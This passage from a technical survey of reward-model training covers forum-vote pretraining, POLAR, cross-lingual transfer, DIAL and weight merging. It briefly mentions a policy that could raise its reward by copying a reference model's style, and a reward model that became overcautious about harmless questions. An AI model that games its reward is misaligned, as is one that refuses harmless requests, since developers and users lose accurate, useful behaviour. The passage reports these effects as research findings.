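More forum data didn't improve agreement with subjective preferences, whether the labels came from visitors to Arena, HelpSteer2's trained annotators or GPT-4. The Qwen team attributes this mainly to style. Early in training, the model was 82% accurate on forum pairs in which the longer answer won but only 57% accurate when the shorter one won. Accuracy on pairs won by the shorter answer then rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed about the same. The model was learning to rely less on length, which would hurt it on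 tests whose raters like long answers.

To separate style from content, the Qwen team predicted each test label from

σ( α · margin + β · style difference ),

where the style difference covers length, lists, headings and bold text, and α and β are fitted to the test set. This correction made a growing difference on Arena and GPT-4 labels as training continued, as the explanation predicts.

Another test used the models to choose the best of 256 responses. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is prompted to favor concise answers, the 72B model's choices kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the prompt doesn't mention concision, its choices were best at 0.6 million pairs.

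Style can't be the whole explanation, though. The correction hardly changed the results for HelpSteer2's annotators, yet more data didn't improve agreement with them either. Even after the correction, the subjective tests showed no clear benefit from more training, which *WorldPM* leaves as an open question.

### How the gain depends on the number of target labels

The Qwen team next fine-tuned reward models on three target preference datasets, using about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, 100,000 from UltraFeedback and 800,000 from RLHFlow. The table shows the unweighted average accuracy, in percent, over the 18 tests in *WorldPM*, corrected for style.

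| Reward model | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no middle stage | 75.8 | 76.7 | 78.6 |
| 7B, after forum pretraining | 78.5 | 77.8 | 79.9 |
| 72B, no middle stage | 78.0 | 79.6 | 82.0 |
| 72B, after forum pretraining | 81.3 | 81.0 | 82.3 |

The middle stage added 2.6 points for the 7B model and 3.3 for the 72B model with 7,000 target pairs, but only 1.3 and 0.3 with 800,000. The 7B model did as well with the middle stage and 7,000 pairs as it did without the middle stage and 800,000 pairs. This comparison overstates the benefit of the middle stage, because the datasets also differ in who labelled them, and the smaller one, HelpSteer2, has unusually careful labels. Training on subsets of different sizes from a single dataset would separate the effect of the number of labels from the effect of their quality.

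The gains were uneven. With 7,000 pairs, the 72B model's accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.8% on a programming test and from 83.1% to 89.8% on OffsetBias, a set of well-written but wrong answers. Its agreement with Arena's human voters rose only from 64.8% to 66.7%.

Fine-tuning can also erase the gains from the middle stage. The pretrained 72B model was about 90% accurate on OffsetBias before training on any target labels. After fine-tuning on 800,000 pairs, its accuracy fell to 87.5%, slightly below the 87.9% of the model without the middle stage.

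Forum pretraining of the reward model also helped the policy trained with it. The Qwen team trained two 72B reward models on its internal preference data, one with forum pretraining and one without, and used each for reinforcement learning on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. On internal tests, the reward model with forum pretraining led to higher scores in programming (64.5 against 56.6) and creative writing (78.1 against 73.5), but made little difference on open questions (71.4 against 70.3).

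### POLAR: learning to tell policies apart

Public votes are plentiful but not unlimited. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, replace them with a task that needs no preference labels. Their method, POLAR, builds its middle stage from a pool of language models:

1. Sample two responses, a₁ and a₂, from one model in the pool.
2. Sample a third response, b, to the same prompt from a different model.
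3. Train the reward model to score a₂ above b when it sees a₁ as a reference.

The loss is

−log σ( r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b) ),

so the score measures how likely it is that the second response came from the same policy as the first. The argument for this starts from DPO's implicit reward, which compares two policies. If a reward amounts to a difference between two policies, then learning to measure such differences should be useful preparation for any reward.

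The middle stage doesn't define which policy is better, so human labels have to supply that. People rank three responses from a single policy, and fine-tuning uses the best one as the reference:

−log σ( r(x, best, second) − r(x, best, third) ).

POLAR deliberately trains the reward model to recognise which policy wrote a response, the same false cue that spoiled some of the synthetic pairs described earlier. During fine-tuning, all three responses come from one policy, so the reward model cannot use the writer's identity to distinguish them and has to use quality instead. The problem may return during reinforcement learning if a stronger model writes the reference responses, because a policy could then raise its reward by copying that model's style.

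#### How much the pretraining contributed

Dou and colleagues trained POLAR models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. Given the top-ranked response as a reference, the 7B model picked the better of the second- and third-ranked responses 5.8 percentage points more often, on average, than the 72B WorldPM model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. Dou and colleagues tested the other reward models with and without the reference and kept the better result, but those models had never trained on references.

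An ablation is more informative. It used each reward model to train InternLM3-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. The table shows the model's average score on 20 benchmarks after each training run; its score before reinforcement learning was 56.5.

| Reward model | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| No policy pretraining | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| No policy pretraining, no references | 57.6 | 59.7 |

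For the 7B model, policy pretraining accounts for 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained, and references account for about one more point. The model without pretraining was competitive at predicting human preferences, so prediction accuracy alone would have understated the benefit of pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on the references left the policy's average at 56.4, so copying them doesn't explain the gain.

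POLAR's loss on telling policies apart fell in proportion to N^(−0.0425) for N parameters, so a model with ten times more parameters has about 9% lower loss. The fit covers models with 50 million to one billion parameters. The loss measures performance on the pretraining task, not agreement with people.

The main experiments don't vary the number of human rankings, so they don't show how many labels POLAR saves. POLAR also needs a reference answer for every prompt used in reinforcement learning. A developer with few comparisons but many good example answers could meet that requirement more easily than one who lacks both.

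### Pretraining pairs for images and video

Two projects from 2026 construct pairs for images and video in which the better item is known in advance. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small head on a frozen vision-language model to score a caption from the web above an altered version of it. They used labelled data only to choose which layer of the model to read. Reading the right intermediate layer instead of the last one raised accuracy by 5.8 points. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the head matched or beat GPT-4o on three benchmarks.

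When Li and colleagues retrained the head on a policy's own outputs, labelled by an automatic checker, the policy described fewer objects that weren't in the image. But the head scored lower on every reward benchmark. As with POLAR, the benchmarks poorly predicted how useful the reward was in practice.

*IsoVRBench* (2026) compares a video reward model trained on constructed pairs with one of the same size trained on human preferences. The model trained on constructed pairs was more accurate on one benchmark (60.1% against 56.3%) and less accurate on three others, by 1.7 to 5.2 points. The model trained on human preferences tended to overrate video generators it had seen in training and underrate new ones. Knowing which two generators made the videos is enough to predict between 74% and 78% of the labels in existing preference benchmarks. Constructed pairs can avoid this shortcut, though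 these results are only indirect evidence for text.

### When the middle stage stops helping

The earlier toy case shows how the benefit can turn into harm. The true weight on the one feature is 1. Suppose the source data give a weight that is off by b, and that fine-tuning treats this weight as if it were worth 50 target pairs. With n real target pairs, the average squared error of the combined estimate is about

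( n / 0.197 + (50b)² ) / (n + 50)²,

compared with 1 / (0.197n) without the source. If the source weight is 1.5, so that b is 0.5, the typical error with 20 target pairs falls from 0.50 to 0.39. The source stops helping at about 108 pairs. Beyond that it does slight harm, with an error of 0.102 instead of 0.101 at 500 pairs. If the source weight is 2, it hurts from the seventh pair on, and with 50 pairs the error rises from 0.32 to 0.52.

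In a real model, the learning rate and the number of training steps largely determine how many target pairs the source data can replace. At a very low rate, the model keeps more of the source preferences, including the wrong ones. A developer who expects a conflict should therefore compare several rates on held-out target pairs, and include a model that skips the middle stage in the comparison.

Such a conflict may arise in safety. As the 72B model in *WorldPM* was trained on more forum pairs, it became better at recognising harmful requests but also too cautious about harmless questions that sounded dangerous. The middle stage did not consistently improve the model's safety test results after fine-tuning.

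Larger language models still benefit from the middle stage. In both Askell and colleagues' experiments and the Qwen team's, larger models gained more when target labels were scarce, probably because they can learn more general features from the public pairs. But the 72B model gained only 0.3 points when it also had 800,000 other preference pairs, so a developer who starts from a finished open reward model should expect little from adding forum votes.

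Much of the measured gain is also in mathematics and programming, where the Qwen team points out that automatic checks can now do much of the reward model's work. Forum pretraining helped less on subjective judgments, which still depend on human labels.

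## Moving a reward model to another language or domain

Preferences about English answers can help train a reward model to score Korean ones, and preferences about short passages can help train one to score long essays. The language or type of text that supplies the preference labels is called the source. The one where the developer needs the reward model is called the target, and it may have no labels.

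### Changes in the text and changes in the preference

Moving a reward model to another language changes the text it scores, and can also change which responses people prefer. If an English summary gets a date wrong, its Spanish translation contains the same mistake, and Spanish readers would mark it down too. But English raters might like a casual reply to a stranger's question, while Korean raters find the same tone rude.

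Let τ be a perfect translation. If only the text changes, then

r*_target(τ(x), τ(y)) = r*_source(x, y) + a constant for the prompt.

The true reward margin between each pair of responses stays the same, so the source labels are still correct. The reward model only has to detect the same qualities in unfamiliar text, and in principle it can do this without target labels.

Unlabelled target text isn't enough to adapt a reward model when preferences change. Unlabelled Korean replies look the same whether Korean raters prefer formal or casual ones. A method that uses only English labels and unlabelled Korean text will therefore produce the same reward model in both cases, and that model must be wrong in one of them. Only target labels, or other information about what the target raters want, can distinguish the two cases. The same problem arises when two people speak the same language but have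 different preferences.

### Scoring answers in a language without labels

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models in one language and used them unchanged in another. For summarisation, they had good-or-bad ratings in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For dialogue, they had preference pairs in English, Spanish and Russian. Every model started from a multilingual language model. In the target language, a policy fine-tuned on example answers wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and the source-language reward model picked the best. For summarisation, they also trained policies by reinforcement learning. A judge compared the results with ordinary responses from the original fine-tuned policy, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

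The language mismatch did almost no harm on average. For best-of-64 summaries in the five languages other than English, the published win rates average 59.3% with a reward model from the same language and 59.6% with one from another of the five. The English reward model averaged 64.7% and beat the target-language model in all five. English had about 14,000 ratings, while the others had roughly 8,000 each, so its lead may come from more or better labels. However, the Russian and Vietnamese reward models made German and English summaries slightly worse than no selection.

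Google's PaLM 2-L judged those comparisons, and people judged a smaller set. In English dialogue (100 human comparisons), the win rate was 71.4% with the Spanish reward model and 67.6% with the English one. For English summaries after reinforcement learning (250 human comparisons), it was 66.2% with the Vietnamese reward model and 61.4% with the English one. With so few comparisons, either lead could be noise, and the Spanish reward model also beat the English one in Spanish dialogue.

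Russian dialogue is closest to what a developer with few labels faces. The Russian reward model had only 2,627 pairs and won 52.5% of the time, while the English one had 22,076 pairs and won 59.6%. PaLM 2-L judged both on only 99 prompts, so the size of this gap is also uncertain.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained in another language can do better because the policy has less chance to exploit its mistakes. A Vietnamese reward model may overrate certain Vietnamese words, but an English policy will rarely write them. Their evidence is thin, since word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model judged its own language and 63% when it judged another.

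A reward model's accuracy did not reliably predict its usefulness. The Vietnamese model matched 71.3% of Vietnamese ratings, only slightly more than the 67.9% expected from always guessing the more common rating, but it improved policies in most languages. Across source languages, the ranking by accuracy was almost unrelated to the ranking by win rate.

### English labels or translated ones

An alternative is to translate the source pairs, keep their labels and train a reward model in the target language. In Wu and colleagues' summarisation test, this gave an average win rate of 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for using the source-language reward model directly.

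In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the same choice on chat, safety and reasoning. They collected 86,000 English pairs, machine-translated them into four languages and trained a separate reward model on each version. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on RewardBench translated into the target language.

| Target language | Llama-3.2-3B, translated pairs | Llama-3.2-3B, English pairs | Qwen2.5-3B, translated pairs | Qwen2.5-3B, English pairs |
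|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

English pairs were better on average every time, but in Chinese that advantage came from the reasoning category. With Llama, switching from translated to English pairs raised accuracy on reasoning from 52.6% to 79.3% but lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 68.7% to 54.7%. Without the reasoning category, the model trained on English pairs averaged 2.8 points lower than the one trained on translated pairs with Llama, and 1.8 points lower with Qwen. A developer of a Chinese chat assistant would therefore have reason to prefer translated pairs.

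Hong and colleagues attribute the advantage of English to how little training on it changes the original language model. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and stacked the five embeddings into a matrix. They then divided the matrix's largest singular value by the sum of all five singular values. This ratio is 1 if the embeddings all point in the same direction, and 0.2 if they are equally long and at right angles to one another. The English-trained reward models stayed closest to the original model, while the Korean-trained ones moved furthest, towards more uniform embeddings. On this account, training on English preserves the features the model uses to read other languages.

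Translation errors could explain much of the result as well. Translated pairs did worst in RewardBench's reasoning category, which consists of code and mathematics, where a translator can easily break an example. Training a reward model on English pairs translated into Chinese and back would help separate the two explanations.

The advantage only partly carried over to policies. When Hong and colleagues used the reward models to choose pairs for DPO on a larger Qwen model, policies trained with the English reward model did better in three of the languages and about equally well in Chinese.

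Translating responses into English before scoring them seems to work worse. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) tested this in five languages, and it lowered the policy's performance in all but English. Translation may remove the differences in wording that the reward model should score.

Reward models can also transfer from other languages to English. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a reward model trained on about 8,000 human comparisons in 13 other languages scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, an English test, while one trained on four times as many English comparisons scored 79.9%. The difference came mostly from the effect of answer length. When the wrong answer became longer, the English-trained model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the other model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

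Language may not be the cause, because a different company supplied the annotators for the non-English data. On JudgeBench, another English test, the English-trained model scored 73.7% and the multilingual one 69.4%. The English-trained model also produced a much better policy, but each policy was trained on prompts from its reward model's dataset, which put the multilingual policy at a disadvantage on English tests.

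### What translated tests leave out

Most of these accuracies come from translated tests. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate and tested 25 models. Average accuracy was about 3% lower than in English for judge models and more than 8% lower for ordinary reward models and DPO-trained policies. Part of the drop comes from the translation itself, since a weaker translator lowered scores by another 1 to 3%. The scores are also dated, as *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B beats the models in the original study.

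Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish at first agreed with 80% to 87% of the translated labels, and with 94% to 98% after revision. The higher figures are weaker evidence of people's preferences than they seem, because most disputes concerned safety pairs in which the annotator had chosen a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. Gureja and colleagues counted these choices as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels to fit the purpose of the test. They had also removed prompts that depended on concepts specific to English. The test therefore measures whether a reward model can apply the same standard in another language, but leaves out many of the cases where the standard might differ. They acknowledge that it doesn't test cultural preferences.

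Evidence from knowledge tests suggests that it matters whether questions are written in the target language or translated into it. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), models' scores on a test written in Chinese had a correlation of 0.68 with human judgments of the models, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated versions of an English test. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) objects that the comparison doesn't control for general ability, since strong models tend to do well on everything.

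*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judge models ranked much the same on machine translations as on versions corrected by professional translators. This is evidence that machine translation is good enough for ranking judges. However, both versions started from the same English questions, so the comparison did not cover the questions that Spanish or Basque speakers would have asked.

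Translated preference pairs remain common. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) made its training and test data by translating 3,000 UltraFeedback examples into five languages with a GPT-5 model. A better translator makes fewer mistakes, but the translated data still contains only the preferences recorded in the English labels.

### Preferences from native speakers

Newer datasets collect these preferences directly. *IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) is an Indonesian dataset that people wrote and annotated from scratch, because translated datasets often sound unnatural and lack local content. *CARE* (2025) collected preferences from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese on questions that depend on culture.

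The amount of labelled data per language is still small. *MENLO* (2025) has 6,423 human-labelled pairs on whether a response sounds native, but they cover 47 language varieties, or about 137 pairs each. That is enough to test a reward model but too few to train one from scratch. Without extra training, judge models did worse than human annotators on these pairs. Training improved them substantially, but some discrepancies with human judgment remained. The French government aims to collect tens of thousands of votes in each language it adds to *compar:IA* (2026), a site where visitors vote on anonymous chatbot answers.

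Reward models may also depend on the languages in their pretraining data. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that scores on cultural questions often changed with the language of the prompt. A reward model based on Qwen was most consistent in Chinese, while two based on Llama and Gemma leaned towards English. The paper suggests this is because Qwen was pretrained mostly on Chinese text and the others mostly on English, but it did not test this by changing the pretraining data.

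Languages with little text on the internet are the hardest targets. *Relic* (2025) reports that reward models trained on widely used languages are often unreliable in less common Indian ones, and proposes putting a few labelled examples in the prompt. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) studied reinforcement learning of policies rather than reward models, and also found that training in other languages helped less in Swahili and Telugu, where data in the language itself brought larger gains. English was often not the best source language. For two of the models, for example, Bengali was the best source for Chinese.

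### DIAL: making source and target look alike

A developer with plenty of unlabelled target text can use it during training. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, do this with a method called DIAL. A language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, which goes to two small heads. The reward head scores the response. The other head, called the critic, learns to tell source text from target text, while the language model learns to make that impossible. Each round of training has four steps:

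1. Embed a batch of labelled source pairs and unlabelled target responses.
2. Hold the language model fixed and train the critic d to increase the gap W = (average of d over source texts) − (average of d over target texts).
3. Hold the critic fixed and train the language model to reduce W.
4. Train the language model and the reward head to rank the source pairs correctly.

In step 2 the critic could make W as large as it liked by multiplying all its scores, so its loss includes a penalty on (‖∇d‖ − 1)², which keeps the slope of d close to 1. With that limit, W approximates the Wasserstein distance between the source and target embeddings. Steps 3 and 4 together minimise

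−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) on source pairs + λW,

where λ sets how strongly the embeddings have to match. The target text affects the loss only through W, which contains no preference labels.

#### Results on translated Reddit answers

Wu and Choudhury used between 13,000 and 20,000 labelled English pairs from each of three Reddit forums and translated the data into Korean, Thai and Chinese. The base model was Gemma-2b. The table shows percentage accuracy on translated test pairs.

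| Forum and language | English labels | DIAL | Translated labels | English + translated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| askscience, Korean | 57 | 63 | 62 | 63 |
| askscience, Thai | 62 | 68 | 67 | 67 |
| askscience, Chinese | 59 | 62 | 62 | 64 |
| legaladvice, Korean | 60 | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| legaladvice, Thai | 63 | 66 | 66 | 72 |
| legaladvice, Chinese | 61 | 68 | 67 | 70 |
| explainlikeimfive, Korean | 65 | 68 | 67 | 70 |
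| explainlikeimfive, Thai | 63 | 65 | 65 | 67 |
| explainlikeimfive, Chinese | 68 | 67 | 68 | 69 |
| Average | 62 | 66 | 66 | 68 |

DIAL improved accuracy in eight of the nine cases. The exception was Chinese on explainlikeimfive, where the English-trained model already did as well as one trained on labels in Chinese.

Wu and Choudhury present the last two columns as upper limits because those models had target labels. But the labels came from translating English pairs, which any developer with a translator can do. Combining English and translated labels gave an average of 68%, two points more than DIAL, and didn't require training a critic. The case for DIAL is therefore stronger where translation is poor or the target is a different type of text.

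Training on translated labels worked better here than training on English ones, the reverse of what Hong and colleagues found. Gemma was pretrained mostly on English, so a reward model built on it and trained on English labels may handle Korean poorly, whereas Hong and colleagues used more multilingual models. The same translator also produced the training and test pairs, which may have helped the models trained on translations.

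#### Other domains, and ten labels

DIAL raised the correlation with human scores from 0.52 to 0.58 when the source was short fragments of student essays and the target was whole essays. Training on labelled essays gave 0.86. Labels on fragments can't reflect how coherent a whole essay is, so matching embeddings probably can't supply that information.

In a test with only ten labelled pairs, source and target came from the same safety dataset. DIAL used another 130,000 unlabelled examples and raised average accuracy from 85% to 92%. Its accuracy was 85%, 97% and 94% on three sets of ten pairs, so the choice of pairs still mattered. The task was also unusually easy, since a model trained on all the labels was right 99.9% of the time.

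DIAL can also treat the policy's latest responses as the target. Wu and Choudhury re-adapted the reward model after every pass of reinforcement learning, and the policy improved faster on a small set of borderline safety questions. This needs no new labels, but it helps only while the source labels still show what makes the new responses good.

### How matching can erase a difference that matters

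Wu and Choudhury support DIAL with a bound:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · W₁(source, target).

The error is the average probability that the reward model gives to the wrong response, K limits how quickly the reward changes between similar texts, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance. The bound assumes that source and target have the same true reward, so it doesn't cover cases where preferences differ between them. Training can't change W₁ because it is measured between the texts themselves. DIAL instead reduces the distance between their embeddings, which helps only if texts with matching embeddings deserve the same reward.

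Suppose half of the English answers in a medical dataset give the correct dose, while 90% of the unlabelled Korean answers do because a better model wrote them. The language model already places every correct answer at 1 and every wrong one at 0 in both languages, so the reward model makes no mistakes. But the averages are 0.5 for English and 0.9 for Korean, so the distance between them is 0.4. If the source loss keeps the English answers where they are, the only way to remove that distance is to move 40 of every 100 Korean answers, all of them correct, from 1 to 0. A correct Korean answer then ties with a wrong one 44% of the time, and accuracy falls from 100% to 78% if a tie counts as half correct.

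A small λ limits this damage, as does choosing unlabelled target responses with about the same mix of quality as the source responses. Neither helps if preferences differ between the source and target. Once English and Korean embeddings match, the reward head has no information about which language it is scoring, so it can't reward a casual tone in one and penalise it in the other.

The embeddings may also align incorrectly, with right answers in the source task matched to wrong answers in the target. Wu and Choudhury give the example of choosing the odd item out, which is a vegetable among fruits in the source task and a fruit among vegetables in the target task. A model that learns to pick whatever isn't a fruit can align the two tasks and still choose the wrong item in the target. They suggest using more varied target data, which makes such shortcuts harder to learn but doesn't rule them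 out.

### What a handful of target labels can show

Thirty target labels are too few to train a reward model, but they can show whether transfer is likely to work. The developer can translate 30 pairs on which English raters were nearly unanimous and ask native speakers to choose the better response in each. If people agree on such pairs 90% of the time, about 27 choices should match the English labels. If only 15 do, either the translation has changed the pairs or the preference differs, and aligning the two languages' embeddings won't help. If the speakers' choices match the English labels but the reward model's don't, the model probably handles the language poorly. A more multilingual base model, training on translated pairs, or DIAL may fix this.

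Each suspected difference needs its own test. For tone, the developer can write 20 pairs of replies with the same content, one formal and one casual. If native speakers choose the formal reply in 17 or more pairs, the result is unlikely to be chance, since coin tosses would produce it about once in 800 tries. A reward model that scores the casual replies higher is then consistently wrong, and more source data of the same kind will only make it more confident.

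Annotators should also label some of the policy's responses to prompts that target users wrote, because translated pairs only cover questions that English speakers asked.

Thirty labels are too few to show which of two similar methods is better. If a reward model gets 24 of 30 pairs right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 63% to 90%. A developer would need about 220 labelled pairs to detect an improvement like the one from 57% to 63% on Korean science answers, assuming the two reward models disagree on a fifth of the pairs. Even then, the gain would be only two standard errors from zero.

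## Merging weights, learning from weaker teachers and reusing imperfect reward models

DIAL and similar methods train on labels from a source language or domain. Often those labels are private or lost, and the developer has only trained models, such as a general reward model, a language model good at mathematics, or an older and smaller reward model. The developer can average the weights of two such models, use a small one to label training pairs for a larger one, or use several to choose which responses people should compare.

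### Why related models can be averaged

Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a useless model. The same position in each network can belong to unrelated features, and the average mixes them up. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so two models fine-tuned from one ancestor still use most positions in the same way. *ACLArena* (2026) describes such models as linearly connected, which in practice means that models on the straight line between them still work. The general formula for a merged model is

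θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ λ_k (θ_k − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the ancestor's weights and θ_k those of the model fine-tuned on task k. The difference θ_k − θ₀ is called a task vector, and λ_k sets how much of it the merged model receives. If the λs add up to 1, the result is a weighted average of the fine-tuned models.

A network's output is roughly linear in its weights when the changes to them are small, so the effects of two task vectors add up. A model with 65% of the change from reward training and 35% of the change from training on mathematics should therefore still score responses, and it should follow calculations better than before. The approximation gets worse as the changes grow.

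### DogeRM: adding mathematics or code to a reward model

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, merged a general reward model with specialised language models. They trained the reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from Llama-2-7B. MetaMath and MAmmoTH are maths models with the same ancestor, and Lin and colleagues trained a code model themselves. None of the specialised models had learned to score responses. The merged weights are

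θ_merged = λ · θ_specialist + (1 − λ) · θ_reward, with λ = 0.35.

The scoring layer comes unchanged from the reward model. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench and how often the highest-scoring of 16 answers was correct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Reward model | Maths | Code | Hard chat | Safety | GSM8K, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmerged | 68.2 | 78.9 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 35.3 |
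| + MetaMath | 79.6 | 85.7 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 40.7 |
| + MAmmoTH | 85.2 | 84.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| + code model | 71.8 | 84.3 | 45.6 | 43.9 | not tested |

Merging with a maths model improved accuracy on mathematics by 11 to 17 points without any new preference labels. With a reward model based on Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 85.0%. The GSM8K gain is smaller but more convincing, because all 16 answers come from one policy. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct answer is a reference solution and the wrong one comes from GPT-4, so a reward model can score well partly by telling the two sources apart. Merging with the code model did not improve the selection of programs on a Python benchmark (17.2% before and after). Lin and colleagues attribute this to the policy, which rarely wrote a correct program among its 16 attempts.

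Accuracy on hard chat and safety pairs fell slightly in every Llama merge. Merging in a specialised model adds competence in its subject but no information about what the target raters like, such as whether maths teachers prefer hints to full solutions.

### Merging a text reward model into a vision-language model

*Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used the same idea to score answers about images. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision consists of an image encoder, an adapter and a language model derived from Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues merged this language model with a text reward model also derived from Llama-3.1-8B. They kept the image encoder and adapter from the vision model and the scoring layer from the reward model.

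They tried weighted averaging and three alternatives that work on task vectors:

- **Task arithmetic** adds λ times each task vector to the ancestor.
- **TIES** first keeps only the largest entries of each task vector. Where the two vectors disagree on whether a weight should go up or down, it follows the direction with the larger total and drops the other entry.
- **DARE** deletes a random share p of the entries and divides the rest by 1 − p, so that the average change stays the same. It can be combined with task arithmetic or TIES.

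Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with two text reward models, Tulu-2.5-RM and Tulu-3-RM. The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a set of preference pairs about images. It also shows how often the answer the reward model picked from eight was correct on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs.

| Method | VL-RewardBench, Tulu-2.5 | TextVQA, Tulu-2.5 | VL-RewardBench, Tulu-3 | TextVQA, Tulu-3 |
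|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| Vision model as judge | 42.9 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 46.4 |
| Text reward model alone | 38.9 | 42.6 | 43.0 | 27.4 |
| Weighted average | 51.0 | 54.7 | 51.5 | 45.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 57.9 | 59.0 | 63.7 | 36.0 |
| TIES | 56.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| DARE + task arithmetic | 59.7 | 58.8 | 65.4 | 36.1 |
| DARE + TIES | 57.4 | 57.3 | 63.2 | 56.9 |

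The merged models clearly beat both of their parents on VL-RewardBench. They also use the image. When it was removed, the accuracy of DARE with task arithmetic fell from 59.7% to 44.5%. But both parents did worse than random choice on this benchmark, and the plain weighted average did only slightly better than random choice.

The Tulu-3 results show the risk of judging a merge by its accuracy on pairs. TIES with Tulu-3 has the highest accuracy in the table but nearly the lowest score on TextVQA, far below what picking answers at random would achieve. Li and colleagues put this down to Tulu-3-RM's own weakness on TextVQA, which most of the merges inherited.

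### Choosing the mixing weight with few labels

The mixing weight is a single number, so finding a good value takes far fewer labels than training a reward model. Lin and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and found that large values hurt performance because they leave little of the reward training. They recommend 0.2 to 0.5, and 0.35 is a sensible default because it worked for both maths models and for Mistral. To merge the reward model with both a maths model and a code model, they used weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, respectively. This kept the full gain on RewardBench's maths pairs (85.2%) and most of the gain on its code pairs (83.0%).

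A small labelled set can show whether the default helps, but not whether 0.30 is better than 0.40. If merging raises accuracy by 17 points and the reward models before and after merging disagree on a quarter of pairs, about 30 pairs put the gain two standard errors from zero. If the models merged at 0.30 and 0.40 differ by two points in accuracy and disagree on a tenth of pairs, the same test needs about 1,000 pairs.

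Li and colleagues chose their settings on 400 pairs about images. For the weighted average with Tulu-2.5-RM, accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 52.5% over 11 weights. With 400 pairs the standard error is 2.5 points, so the best of 11 models guessing independently at random would be expected to score about 54%. These scores therefore gave no real basis for choosing a weight. The best settings also differed between benchmarks, and the validation pairs came from yet another dataset.

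In mathematics, a developer can avoid preference labels by collecting problems with known answers and checking how often each merged model picks a correct solution from several samples. The validation set should also include some safety pairs, since a search on mathematics alone wouldn't reveal losses in safety.

Lin and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on the validation pairs instead. Fine-tuning on a small set of maths pairs left GSM8K performance unchanged at 35.2%. But the published accuracies suggest that this set held only 32 pairs, and the researchers went through it once, in batches of eight, with a very low learning rate. Four such small updates could hardly have changed the model, so the result is weak evidence about careful fine-tuning.

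Merging can fail even when the models share a starting point. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) merged a reward model for generated images with the vision-language model it was fine-tuned from, to try to restore visual skills that preference training had damaged. The merged models were no better than the fine-tuned one at predicting preferences or understanding images. Their image-understanding scores were lower than linear interpolation between the two original models' scores would predict, and the shortfall was largest when the merged model contained only a little of the fine-tuned one.

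### Learning from a weaker teacher

Merging requires two models of the same shape. A developer who wants to replace a reward model of 1 billion parameters with one of 8 billion can use the old model's labels instead of its weights. This is weak-to-strong training:

1. Train a small reward model, the teacher, on labelled pairs.
2. For each new pair, record the probability q that the teacher gives to the first response.
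3. Train the larger model, the student, on these pairs with q as the soft label.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses hard labels in the third step.

This resembles labelling with a judge model, except that the labelling model is weaker than the one it trains. The student can still outperform its teacher because its pretraining gave it richer features. With those features, it can easily learn the pattern behind the correct labels but may be unable to fit the teacher's haphazard mistakes. Mistakes that follow a simple pattern, such as a preference for long answers, are just as easy to learn, so the student copies them.

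In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a set-up in which a strong student model learns from a weaker teacher's labels, as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Students improved on their teachers much less in reward modelling than in ordinary language tasks.

#### Testing students on other datasets

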